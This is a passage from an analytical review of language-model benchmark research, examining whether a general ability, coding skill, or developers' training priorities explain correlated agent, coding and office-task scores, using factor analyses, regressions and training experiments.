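Developers' priorities could explain this pattern. If one company trained its models on both desktop and office tasks, and another focused on mathematics and vision, scores on the desktop and office tests would correlate across the two companies' models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) similarly argue that, in model comparisons generally, one family may seem better only because it has had more training on the kind of task being tested.

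Epoch AI takes the component as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if one ability determined performance on every task. Even that is inconclusive, because specialised training might also improve performance on other tasks.

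The tests with the largest positive weights are desktop and office tasks, which is odd if a focus on agentic coding produced the component. Coding skill may have carried over to this other work, as the mediation claim predicts, but then the coding tests should have moved at least as much as the desktop tests, because the improvement would have had to pass through coding. Instead, the coding tests have smaller weights. Direct training on desktop work would explain this more simply. The mediation claim could still be true if OpenAI had improved its models' coding by the same amount, because programming tests would then not show an advantage for Anthropic.

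*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that a model's origin affects the components themselves. It analyses 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, most of which are existing base models that other people trained further. The leaderboard's six benchmarks include no programming or agent tests. The first three components explain 76%, 15% and 6% of the variation.

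Jin and colleagues then repeated the analysis separately for the descendants of each of the eight most common base models. For five of them, the first three components spanned almost the same space, with distances of 0.03 or less. The spaces for the other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, were 0.23 to 0.36 away from those five. Analyzing all the models together therefore mixes differences within and between families.

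They also hid some scores of models descended from Qwen2.5-14B and tried to estimate the missing values. Their errors were smaller when they used only other descendants of the same base model than when they used the whole leaderboard. This matters for Epoch AI's table, where the five most similar models may come from a different developer with different priorities.

The evidence that the second component is an ability would be stronger if the component also appeared among models from a single developer. For example, Claude models that did unusually well on OSWorld for their general level should also do unusually well on The Agent Company. The models at the two ends of the component date from 2024 and 2025, so newer releases would show whether the pattern has outlasted developers' priorities in those years.

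### Giving every model the same preparation

Epoch AI also suggests deciding between the deep and contingent worlds by finding a benchmark of some unusual skill and checking whether it still correlates with general capability. But Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving every model the same practice before the test.

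Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models. For each benchmark, they gave every model the same practice examples, up to 50,000, and kept the version of each model that did best on a separate validation set. They then compared the trained models' scores with those of the original models.

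The benchmarks ranked the models much more consistently after the practice. Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of models in the same order, rose from an average of 0.52 to 0.76. In plainer terms, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs before the practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The components changed as well:

| Models | Component | Without practice | After practice |
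|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | First | 70% | 86% |
| All 61 | Second | 13% | 7% |
| Qwen family only | First | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen family only | Second | 9% | 2% |

Much of the apparent second dimension was therefore a difference in preparation. The practice also seems to have revealed differences that already existed. Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models, before any practice, by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. These rankings agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after practice (tau of 0.78).

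This supports a version of the deep world in which models differ mainly in one kind of potential. It also supports part of the contingent account, because the released models' scores depended on which tasks their developers had prepared them for. A component like "Claudiness" could then arise without any lasting difference in what the models can learn.

The result may not extend to agents, because none of the 24 benchmarks tests programming or agent work and nearly all are multiple choice. Practice with multiple-choice questions may mostly teach a model the form of the answer, while desktop work may require skills that take far more training. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the first component rise with the computing power used to train them. Kearns's objection that model size produces much of the general factor therefore applies here too.

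Equal preparation can also make a narrower ability easier to see, as the mathematics results show. Zhang and colleagues report average agreement within and between six categories of benchmarks. Before equal preparation, agreement between the two mathematics tests (0.55) was about the same as their average agreement with the other categories (0.57). Afterward, agreement was higher between the two tests (0.84) than with the other categories (0.72). This is weak evidence for a mathematics factor because it comes from only one pair of tests, but it means that a coding factor could also become clearer after equal preparation, even as the general component grew.

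*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extended the idea to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour answers that earn a reward. The method first trains a model on one question with a known answer. It then gives the model the benchmark's other questions without their answers and, for each one, rewards the answer the model produces most often.

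They applied this preparation to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several models that other researchers had built from it. In the published scores, those models beat the original by an average of 27 percentage points on mathematics tests. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. Only the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had been trained on the answers of a much stronger model, kept an advantage. Some specialised training therefore adds more than familiarity with the test.

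Wang and Heckel point out that their method is poorly suited to programming, because agreement between several programs is not a reliable sign that they are correct. They leave agent tasks to future work. A comparable experiment on the second component would give Claude and OpenAI models the same practice at desktop and office work. If Claude's advantage disappeared while its coding scores stayed the same, practice would explain the component better than coding skill does.

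### Clusters of benchmarks

Another way to look for a coding group is to sort benchmarks by how similarly they rank models, without extracting components. A 2026 cluster analysis started with 577 models and 50 benchmarks from Epoch's public data and kept 27 of the benchmarks. It expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the benchmark's average. The distance between two benchmarks was the average difference between these scores across the models that had taken both.

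Three clustering methods all produced a group that contains SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebDev Arena (building websites), APEX-Agents (tasks across several tools) and GDPval (professional work). This group combines software work with other economically useful work, which fits the idea of a shared agent dimension, but it also includes chess puzzles. Reasoning over several steps might connect chess to agent work, but this explanation was proposed after the result was known.

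The other software tests make coding skill a less convincing explanation of the first group. GSO-Bench, WeirdML and a version of SWE-bench in which the model has only a command line were in a different group, along with abstract puzzles and hard mathematics. If coding skill explained the first group, the two versions of SWE-bench should have been in the same group.

The split may reflect the available data more than differences in skill. Many pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common, so the distances between them are noisy. An earlier version of the analysis filled in missing scores with averages and grouped the benchmarks mainly by release date. The later version doesn't fill in scores this way, but it still uses different sets of models to compare different pairs of benchmarks.

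### Four abilities instead of one

An item response model from September 2026 extends the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability per test-taker to four. Each benchmark has four positive loadings that determine how much each ability counts. The prediction also uses a difficulty setting and an allowance for guessing. The test-takers include language models and nine levels of human performance, from an average person to committees of experts.

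The names of the axes come from the benchmarks that draw on one ability and almost nothing else:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology tests, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

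SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, therefore shares an axis with the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects in many fields. Long software tasks group together with long tasks of other kinds, as they did in the first cluster. This grouping fits an agent dimension better than a coding dimension, since much freelance work involves no software repair.

Short programming exercises would provide a better test, but the benchmarks that define the axes don't include any. If these exercises loaded mainly on the agentic axis, its benchmarks could have coding skill in common. If they loaded on the same axis as science questions, writing a short program and completing a long software task would depend on different abilities.

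The data are thin for estimating four abilities. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure arrived at two different sets of axes. Adding two assumptions produced a single set. The first is that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and the second is that each new model in a family will probably improve on the last.

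Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution. Both solutions have the same axes, but different values for the human levels and for 18 older or small models on the agentic axis. The meaning of the axis is therefore more stable than some of the scores on it, although the axis still depends on the two assumptions.

The axes may also partly reflect the age of the benchmarks. The eight tests that best define the legacy axis have no results from models released after mid-2024, while the agentic tests are recent and difficult. The factor model also has no separate general factor, so Jensen's objection to rotation applies. A high loading on the agentic axis therefore does not show that agent success depends more on a special ability than on general ability.

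The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the fitting better than a three-ability model and much better than a one-ability model. However, more dimensions do not always help. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted item response models to results from 102 language models and found that a separate one-ability model for each benchmark worked better than either multidimensional models or a single ability across all the benchmarks. The number of useful dimensions therefore depends on whether the aim is to describe one benchmark or to compare many.

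### Is coding necessary for agent work?

The four-axis model is compensatory, meaning that a strong ability can make up for a weak one. For a task with a difficulty of zero and loadings of one on coding (c) and planning (p), the chance of success is S(c + p), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). In a non-compensatory model, the task requires both abilities, so the chance of success is the product S(c) × S(p).

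The claim that agents need coding skill is non-compensatory, because it implies that good planning cannot rescue a model that codes badly. Here are two invented models whose abilities have the same sum:

| Model | Coding | Planning | Compensatory chance | Non-compensatory chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| Good planner, poor coder | −2 | 4 | 88% | 12% |

A few models like the poor coder would be enough to tell the two theories apart. Models with balanced abilities are much less useful for this, because if coding and planning are equal in every model, a compensatory curve with a suitable loading and difficulty stays within three percentage points of the non-compensatory one. Most real models are closer to the balanced case, since general ability raises most skills together.

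A non-compensatory version of the four-axis model did not converge, meaning the fitting procedure did not reach a stable solution. An intermediate version, which added interactions between abilities, converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. Because each test-taker has only six scores, these failures are weak evidence against the claim that coding is necessary. They also mean that the agentic axis does not support the claim.

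*Agent psychometrics* shows that the way two abilities are combined can make little difference to predictions, though it studied the abilities of models and harnesses instead of coding and planning. It compared several combination rules on SWE-bench Verified by the probability that a successful run had received a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the abilities gave 0.939. Using only the weaker ability and using only the stronger both gave 0.937, even though these two rules express opposite theories of how an agent succeeds.

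### Separating the model from the harness

*Agent psychometrics* separates the model from the harness, so it can also test how much different kinds of software agent work have in common. It covers SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which together involve repairing code, working in a command line and making programs faster. Using one ability per model across all four benchmarks, it predicted unseen results with a score of 0.930 on the same measure.

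The method also worked for new pairings of a known model with a known harness, scoring 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Predictions based only on how many other agents had solved each task scored 0.852 and 0.839. As a further check, the method's estimates of model ability correlated at 0.974 with estimates from runs in a single harness, Terminus 2.

A single ability therefore predicts performance well within software agent work. But the four benchmarks contain no science questions, short programming exercises or agent tasks from other fields, so the shared ability could be coding, general ability or skill at long tasks. The predictions would be equally good in each case.

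The model ranking shows little sign of a dominant Claude advantage in this kind of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first with an ability of 3.66, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex with 3.44 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.33. On a task that Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing, Gemini 3.1 Pro would succeed about 58% of the time. These models are newer than those at the ends of Epoch AI's second component, so the comparison can't show whether earlier Claude models had an advantage in software work.

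The harnesses differed more than these three models did. The estimated abilities are −0.46 for mini-SWE-agent and 0.55 for OpenHands CodeAct 2.1. Moving the same model from the first harness to the second would raise a 50% chance of success to about 73%. Individual harness estimates can be unreliable, because 46 of the 72 harnesses appear with only one model. *Agent psychometrics* warns that simply adding model and harness abilities may stop working as developers train models together with specialised harnesses.

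Differences between harnesses affect any factor analysis that has one score per model and benchmark. If one developer's models run in better harnesses on several agentic tests, their scores on those tests will rise together and may form a separate component.

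## Predicting agent scores from tests that involve no agent

Another way to find out what agents need is to predict their scores from ordinary tests, such as exam questions and short programs, and see which tests matter most to the prediction. Researchers make such predictions mainly to save money, because running one model on an agentic benchmark can cost thousands of dollars. The claim that programming drives agent performance comes from a 2024 study of this kind, in which a programming test received the largest weight. A 2026 study predicted agent scores fairly well from tests that included few programming questions. Changes in the models probably explain much of this difference, since models in 2024 varied greatly on short programming exercises that most current models pass.

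### The regression behind the claim

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* predicts scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. It uses 27 instruction-tuned models across the two. Each model's scores on seven ordinary tests first become three components, P₁, P₂ and P₃, as in the paper's analysis of base models. The predicted agent score Y, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

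Y = (1 − h) + h · S(β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + β₃P₃ + α),

where S is again the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x), the β values are the weights on the components, and α is a constant. The value of h allows for a lowest possible score above zero. It came out at 0.99 for AgentBench and 0.97 for AgentBoard, so the lowest possible predictions are 1% and 3%.

To test the equation, the paper held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the equation to the rest. The equation predicted the held-out models' scores accurately, even though they were more than 10 percentage points above the others. When the paper held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the equation somewhat underestimated the strong models' scores.

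The next step was to find out which tests the predictions relied on. Each component is a weighted sum of test scores, so the equation can be rewritten in terms of the tests. The weight on a test is

w = β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂ + β₃γ₃,

where γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are the test's weights in the three components. For example, if HumanEval had weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 in the components, and the components had weights of 3, 2 and 1 in the prediction, HumanEval's weight would be 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.0. These are the actual results:

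| Test | What it tests | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| ARC-C | Common-sense reasoning | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Winogrande | Common-sense reasoning | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag | Common-sense reasoning | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.42 | 2.28 |

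Suppose a model's predicted score is 20% on both AgentBench and AgentBoard. If its HumanEval score rose by 10 percentage points and its other scores stayed the same, the prediction would rise to about 24% on AgentBench and 25% on AgentBoard. The same gain on MMLU would have nearly the same effect on the AgentBench prediction but almost no effect on the AgentBoard prediction.

According to the paper's introduction, the equation "identifies programming capabilities as driving agent performance", but the weights support a weaker claim. HumanEval is the only test with a large weight on both benchmarks, but its weight on AgentBench is barely larger than that of general knowledge, and school mathematics also has a large weight on AgentBoard.

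### Why HumanEval might get too much credit

The seven weights all come from three numbers, β₁, β₂ and β₃, so the fit can't change one test's weight without changing others. The components also give more weight to tests on which the models' scores differ widely, because the paper centred the scores but did not rescale them to the same spread.

If two hypothetical tests measure exactly the same ability, but scores on test A vary four times as much as scores on test B, their first component gives A a weight of 0.97 and B a weight of 0.24. A will always have four times the weight of B after the mapping, even though either test alone would predict agent scores equally well.

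The real tests differ in spread by nearly as much. Among the models the paper lists, the standard deviation is about 25 percentage points on HumanEval, 16 on MMLU and 7 on Winogrande, so Winogrande could hardly have received a large weight. Spread does not fully explain the weights, since MMLU scores also vary considerably and MMLU still has almost no weight on AgentBoard.

Differences in measurement may also have raised HumanEval's weight in the prediction. The paper ran HumanEval on all the models with the same software, but for GPT and Claude models it took the other scores from the developers' own reports. Inconsistent procedures add noise to a test's scores, which usually lowers that test's weight and raises the weight of a less noisy test that correlates with it.

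HumanEval also comes close to separating commercial models from open ones. All six GPT and Claude versions scored at least 59% on it, compared with two of the 20 open models that had a score. If the commercial models were better agents for some other reason, such as more training in following instructions, part of the correlation between HumanEval and agent scores would reflect that reason instead of programming ability. MMLU separates the two groups just as well, so it is hard to tell how much programming and knowledge each contribute to agent scores.

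The two tests with written answers, HumanEval and GSM8K, have the two largest weights on AgentBoard. These weights could also partly reflect skill at writing in an exact format, which an agent needs for its actions.

AgentBench's eight kinds of task include some that require programming, such as writing shell commands for an operating system or queries for a database. A programming test should help predict scores on these tasks even if other agent tasks don't require programming. But this overlap can't explain why HumanEval has a larger weight in predicting scores on AgentBoard, which consists mainly of household simulations, games, websites and tool use. That larger weight is the best evidence in the paper that coding tests also predict performance on tasks other than coding.

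Even there, it is unclear whether a separate programming dimension is necessary. Of the numbers of components the paper tried, two or three predicted agent scores best. The equations also had little testing on later models. The paper published them in May 2024 as predictions for future models, but its September follow-up reported results for arithmetic, language and reasoning tasks and none for agents.

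### From a weight to the effect of code training

HumanEval's weight does not show how improving one model's coding would change its agent scores. The weight may exist because developers worked on both programming and agent tasks, as in the invented example with four tests.

Lemur, one of the 27 models, is a likely case of this. It is a 70-billion-parameter model from a project that set out to combine language and code for agents. It scored 59% on HumanEval, compared with 32% for the chat version of Llama 2 of the same size. If Lemur is also a better agent, the regression will attribute the difference to programming ability, even though its developers were trying to improve both programming and agent performance.

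We can also ask what the equations imply about models trained on code. The version of CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters scored 40% on HumanEval and the chat version of Llama 2 scored 12%, but CodeLlama did worse on MMLU and the other multiple-choice tests. This is how those differences change the sum inside the S-shaped function, leaving GSM8K aside:

| Source of the difference | AgentBench | AgentBoard |
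|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +0.72 | +0.92 |
| The five multiple-choice tests | −0.57 | +0.16 |
| Total | +0.16 | +1.08 |

CodeLlama's profile would raise a model's predicted score from 5% to only 6% under the AgentBench equation, but to 9% under the AgentBoard equation. The 9% figure could change with GSM8K, because each 10 points that CodeLlama loses on that test would subtract 0.23 from the AgentBoard total.

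On AgentBench, the loss of general knowledge therefore cancels most of the benefit of better coding. But the two equations give totals that differ by a factor of about seven, and neither result comes from training a model and running it as an agent.

### Weak correlations among newer models

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) reached a different result with newer models. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and EvalPlus all correlated only weakly with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software. This was true even of EvalPlus, a programming test that combines stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises.

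The problem may be that the models' scores on these tests are too similar. Six of the models scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU but differed by 30 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. Qin and colleagues note that scores on the other two tests did not differ much between models either.

When the models in a sample have similar scores on a test, the correlation falls even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. Let r be the correlation across a wide range of models, and let u be the spread of test scores in the narrower sample, as a fraction of the original spread. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter around it, the correlation in the narrower sample is

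r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the correlation across all models is 0.85, it would be 0.44 in a sample with 30% of the original spread and 0.16 in a sample with 10%. With only a dozen models, a correlation of 0.16 could easily come out negative by chance.

Qin and colleagues also took the ordinary test scores from base models but the SWE-bench Verified scores from the instruction-tuned versions. Each developer trained its base model further to produce the instruction-tuned version, and this training may have included a lot of agent work or very little. Differences in this training would weaken the correlation for every test, including tests of skills that agents need.

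The weak correlation for EvalPlus is therefore poor evidence that coding is unimportant. The same reasoning applies to MMLU and GSM8K, so the comparison isn't evidence that general knowledge or mathematics matters more than coding.

### How a saturated test loses its correlation

A ceiling makes the problem worse, because luck then determines much of the remaining difference between scores. Here are eight invented models whose success as agents depends entirely on coding skill:

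| Model | Coding skill | Agent score | Short coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 40% |
| B | 2 | 15% | 64% |
| C | 3 | 25% | 83% |
| D | 4 | 35% | 92% |
| E | 5 | 45% | 97% |
| F | 6 | 55% | 96% |
| G | 7 | 65% | 98% |
| H | 8 | 75% | 96% |

The short coding test has a correlation of 0.85 with the agent score across all eight models, but −0.13 among the four strongest, E to H. Coding skill still completely determines how these four rank as agents, but the short test is too imprecise to measure their differences in skill. On a test with 100 exercises, a model that passes 97% on average will typically score 1.7 points above or below that by luck, which is as large as the differences between the four models.

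The 2024 regression resembles the full table. Its models ranged from 0% to 90% on HumanEval, so the test could separate them. Current models are closer to the last four rows, and the same test would do little to predict their agent scores.

The ceiling also affects the 2024 equations. For a model with a perfect score on all seven tests, they predict a score of only 0.62 on AgentBench and 0.59 on AgentBoard. Any two such models would have the same predicted scores, no matter how much they differed as agents.

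A harder programming test would restore the missing information. In the invented example, a test on which models E to H scored 20%, 35%, 50% and 65% would predict their agent scores perfectly. A fair comparison of coding with other skills therefore needs tests that are about equally difficult for the models in the sample.

### Questions taken from the work of agents

Qin and colleagues built a set of questions that a base model can answer without acting as an agent. They collected successful attempts at real tasks and turned individual steps into multiple-choice questions or short completions. One question might show the first several steps of a software repair and ask for the best next plan. Others might ask for the next command or the part of a file that contains the fault. The wrong answers were later steps from the same attempt, failed repairs, or right answers that a language model had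 made worse.

One set of questions covers software engineering and the other covers deep research, in which an agent searches the web and writes an answer or report. The research questions, which don't involve repairing software, ask a model to choose a search plan, answer a question using a record of earlier searches, pick the best of several reports or decide which statements a web page supports.

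Scores on both sets correlated strongly with scores on SWE-bench Verified. This is unsurprising for the software set, since some of its questions come from SWE-bench Lite, a related collection of repair tasks. The research set's correlation is more informative, because questions about web research should predict software repair scores poorly if those scores differ between models mainly because of coding ability.

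Across the 14 base models, average scores on the software and research questions have a correlation of 0.92. Part of this comes from the wide range of model sizes, from 1.7 billion to a trillion parameters, but the correlation is still 0.77 without the three smallest models. Some models rank differently on the two sets. Kimi K2 has the highest average on the software questions (53%) but the fifth highest on the research questions (also 53%), where DeepSeek-V3.1 leads with 66%.

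This agreement fits a general factor or a shared skill at agent work better than a separate coding factor, but it could also reflect training data. Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B are similar in size, yet Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher on the software questions and 49% higher on the research questions, in relative terms. Qin and colleagues suggest that the main cause is whether developers chose the training data with agents in mind. They did not test this by training models on different data, but if they are right, that one choice can raise both scores.

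The question formats also affect the correlations. Both sets use long inputs, and removing the longest questions strengthened the correlations with SWE-bench Verified. Many questions also require choosing the best of several plans. A model that is good at comparing long options could do well on both sets without being equally good at software and research.

### Predicting agent scores from 100 questions

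*PACE* uses individual questions instead of average test scores. It looks among 44,238 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks for 100 that together predict a given agentic benchmark. The 14 models include GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and two coding-specialised models, GPT 5.2 Codex and Qwen3 Coder. All ran in the same harness, OpenHands, so harness differences can't explain the results.

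The method ranks the questions in two ways. The first ranking uses the correlation between the models' results on a question and their agent scores, ignoring its sign. The second multiplies this correlation by a measure of how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the pool. Each ranking supplies part of the 100 questions, and a regression turns a model's answers into a predicted agent score.

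To test the method, *PACE* left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and then predicted the missing model's score. The table also shows how many of the 100 questions come from benchmarks that involve generating code:

| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Code generation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 3 |
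| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 22 |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 8 |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest prediction error but also the lowest rank correlation. This suggests that the models score similarly on that benchmark, in which case even a crude prediction would have a small error. The correlations are therefore a better guide to how well the questions separate the models.

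Programming benchmarks supply about a sixth of the questions in the pool, so a random selection of 100 would include about 16 programming questions. *PACE* chose fewer than that for three of the four agentic benchmarks. It chose 22 for the fourth, SWE-bench Multimodal, but 20 of those came from RepoBench, which tests code completion in large repositories and also counts as a test of code search and long inputs.

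The selection for SWT-Bench is especially odd. This benchmark asks an agent to write test code that exposes a software fault, but none of the 100 questions selected to predict its scores are about generating code. Instead, 56 are about planning and 44 involve pictures or web pages. None come from MMLU, although it supplies nearly half the pool. The selected questions can evidently predict an agent's success without testing the skills that the work requires.

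SWE-bench Verified contains only text and code, but 65 of the 100 questions used to predict its scores involve images. *PACE* explains that these questions separate the strongest models most clearly, while most of the 14 models can already handle the direct coding questions. The problem in the invented table also applies to single questions, because a question that every model answers correctly can't correlate with agent scores.

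Saturation is a plausible but incomplete explanation. The pool also includes 2,870 questions from LiveCodeBench and 4,253 from DebugBench, and some of these may still be difficult for current models. If so, saturation would not explain why the method did not select them. Reporting the 14 models' scores on each programming benchmark would show how many useful coding questions were available.

### Chance and the choice of questions

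With so few models and so many questions, some questions will match the agent scores by luck. Suppose that the questions had nothing to do with agent work and that, for each one, a random six of the 13 models used for fitting answered correctly. There are 1,716 ways to choose six models from 13, so among 44,238 such questions we would expect about 26 where the six correct models were exactly the six best agents.

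Another 26 would have the opposite pattern, with only the six worst agents answering correctly. *PACE* can select these too, because it ignores the sign of the correlation. A selected question may therefore be one that good agents tend to fail, and such a question is a poor guide to what agents need.

Leaving out one model at a time protects the reported accuracy from much of this problem, since a question that fits the other models by chance is unlikely to predict the one left out. It does not make the individual questions safer to interpret, and *PACE* warns that their weights may be unreliable with only 14 models.

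Its comparison with Lasso, a standard regression method that keeps only some of the questions, shows that a close fit can be misleading. When Lasso was fitted to all 14 models, the average rank correlation between its fitted scores and the real ones was 0.99. When it had to predict scores for models left out of the fitting, the correlation fell to 0.46. Someone who relied only on the first result to describe which skills matter to agents would have based much of the description on chance patterns.

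The number of questions also makes little difference. With only 25, the average rank correlation was 0.83, about the same as with 100, so a small number is apparently enough to put the models in roughly the right order. We would expect this if one general dimension accounted for most of the differences between the models, although a different mixture of skills could produce the same order in a sample this small.

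GAIA is the most relevant of the four to the dominance claim because it is the only one that isn't a software test. The predictions of GAIA scores used 100 questions, only three of them on code generation, and reached a rank correlation of 0.79. Coding tests are therefore unnecessary for predicting this kind of agent work among these models. This is evidence against a large separate contribution from coding, but it is weak because the other questions may indirectly measure coding skill.

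A stronger test would use the questions chosen to predict one agentic benchmark to predict another. If the questions chosen for GAIA predicted SWE-bench Verified scores as well as those chosen for SWE-bench Verified did, general ability would explain most of the results. Researchers could then add difficult programming questions to both sets. If predictions improved only for SWE-bench Verified, that would point to a skill specific to software, but if they also improved for GAIA, that would support a wider role for coding.

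## Training experiments: what carries over between coding and other agent work

A training experiment gives extra training to one of two copies of a model, then compares the two. The copies have the same size and developer, so any difference between them must come from the training or from chance. These experiments are the closest available test of the mediation claim, which is that general ability raises agent success by raising coding skill.

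The results don't fit the strong form of that claim well. Training on short programs barely improved agents that repair software, but training on office tasks did improve them. However, most of the evidence comes from single training runs, and the main experiment that trained an agent on coding tasks tested it only on software and command-line work.

### What each explanation predicts

If coding skill is the main route to agent success, code training should also improve agents at work outside software, such as serving customers or preparing spreadsheets. Agent training without code should do little for software tasks. The main rival explanation is a general skill at long tasks, which includes finding the relevant information, keeping track of all the requirements and checking the result. Models may also learn mostly the particular kind of work they practise. The explanations predict different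 effects:

| Explanation | Training on short programs | Training on long software tasks | Training on long office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding skill is the main route | Software and office agents improve | Both improve | Software agents hardly change |
| General skill at long tasks | Neither improves much | Both improve | Both improve |
| Skills specific to each kind of work | Neither improves much | Only software agents improve | Only office agents improve |

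Long software tasks can't separate coding skill from skill at long tasks, because they require both. Short programs and office tasks separate the two better.

Even training experiments change more than coding skill. Examples of code also teach a model to write in an exact format, and records of successful agents teach it to keep going until the task is done. Researchers therefore need to measure coding skill separately and give a comparison copy of the model an equal amount of other training, but experiments so far have rarely done both.

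### Llama 2 with and without code training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, made an early comparison using models that Meta had already released. They ran Llama 2 and its code-trained descendant CodeLlama on the benchmark's eight kinds of agent task. These are the scores for the two sizes at which they tested both models:

| Task | Llama 2 7B | CodeLlama 7B | Llama 2 13B | CodeLlama 13B |
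|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system commands | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Database queries | 8.0 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Questions about a knowledge graph | 2.1 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Card game | 6.9 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Household tasks | 0.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Web shopping | 11.6 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 43.8 |
| Web browsing | 7.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
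| Overall | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The overall score divides each result by the average of all 27 models on that task, then averages across tasks. The code-trained model scored higher at the smaller size and lower at the larger one. Liu and colleagues concluded that code training helps with tasks that follow a fixed procedure, such as shopping, but may harm general thinking, as in the card game.

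The card game accounts for the whole decline at the larger size. Without it, the overall score would rise from 0.57 to 0.64. The test had only 20 games, and a score of zero may mean that the model failed to write its moves in the required format. Across all the models, 38.5% of card games ended for that reason, so CodeLlama may have failed the game without being any worse at strategy.

The shopping task involves no programming, so a gain caused by code training would be good evidence for mediation. The score rose by 14 points at one size and 19 at the other, but the models also differed in the training that taught them to follow instructions. Vicuna 13B, which has the same Llama 2 base and was trained on user-shared conversations with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, scored 41.7 on shopping, almost as much as CodeLlama. A change in conversational training can therefore produce nearly the same gain without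 a special stage of code training.

Performance on the operating system task, where an agent writes shell commands, hardly changed at either size. If better coding had caused the gain in shopping, it should have raised performance on this task at least as much.

### Code in the first stage of training

Other researchers varied the amount of code in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared models pretrained with code to models pretrained only on text. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%, in relative terms. Performance on programming tasks rose twelvefold.

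A relative gain of 8.2% would raise a score of 50% to about 54%, so the benefit outside programming was modest. None of these measures is an agent task. The models were also small. They had 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs' performance at non-coding tasks*, though the researchers expected the result to hold for larger models.

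Language models seem to reason best in ordinary language when code makes up a moderate share of their training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and put the best share at 15% to 25%. Reasoning could peak there even if coding skill itself improves it, because more code leaves less room for ordinary text.

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) studied fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected examples. It compared models without fine-tuning to models fine-tuned on code, ordinary language, or an equal mixture of the two. Either the code model or the mixture model did best on 64% of ordinary language tasks and 86% of math and code-understanding tasks.

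Two of the three fine-tuned versions included code, so if all three were equally good and always beat the original model, a version with code would come first 67% of the time. The 86% for mathematics is well above that, so code seems to have helped there. The count alone gives little reason to think that code helped with ordinary language, where the figure was 64%.

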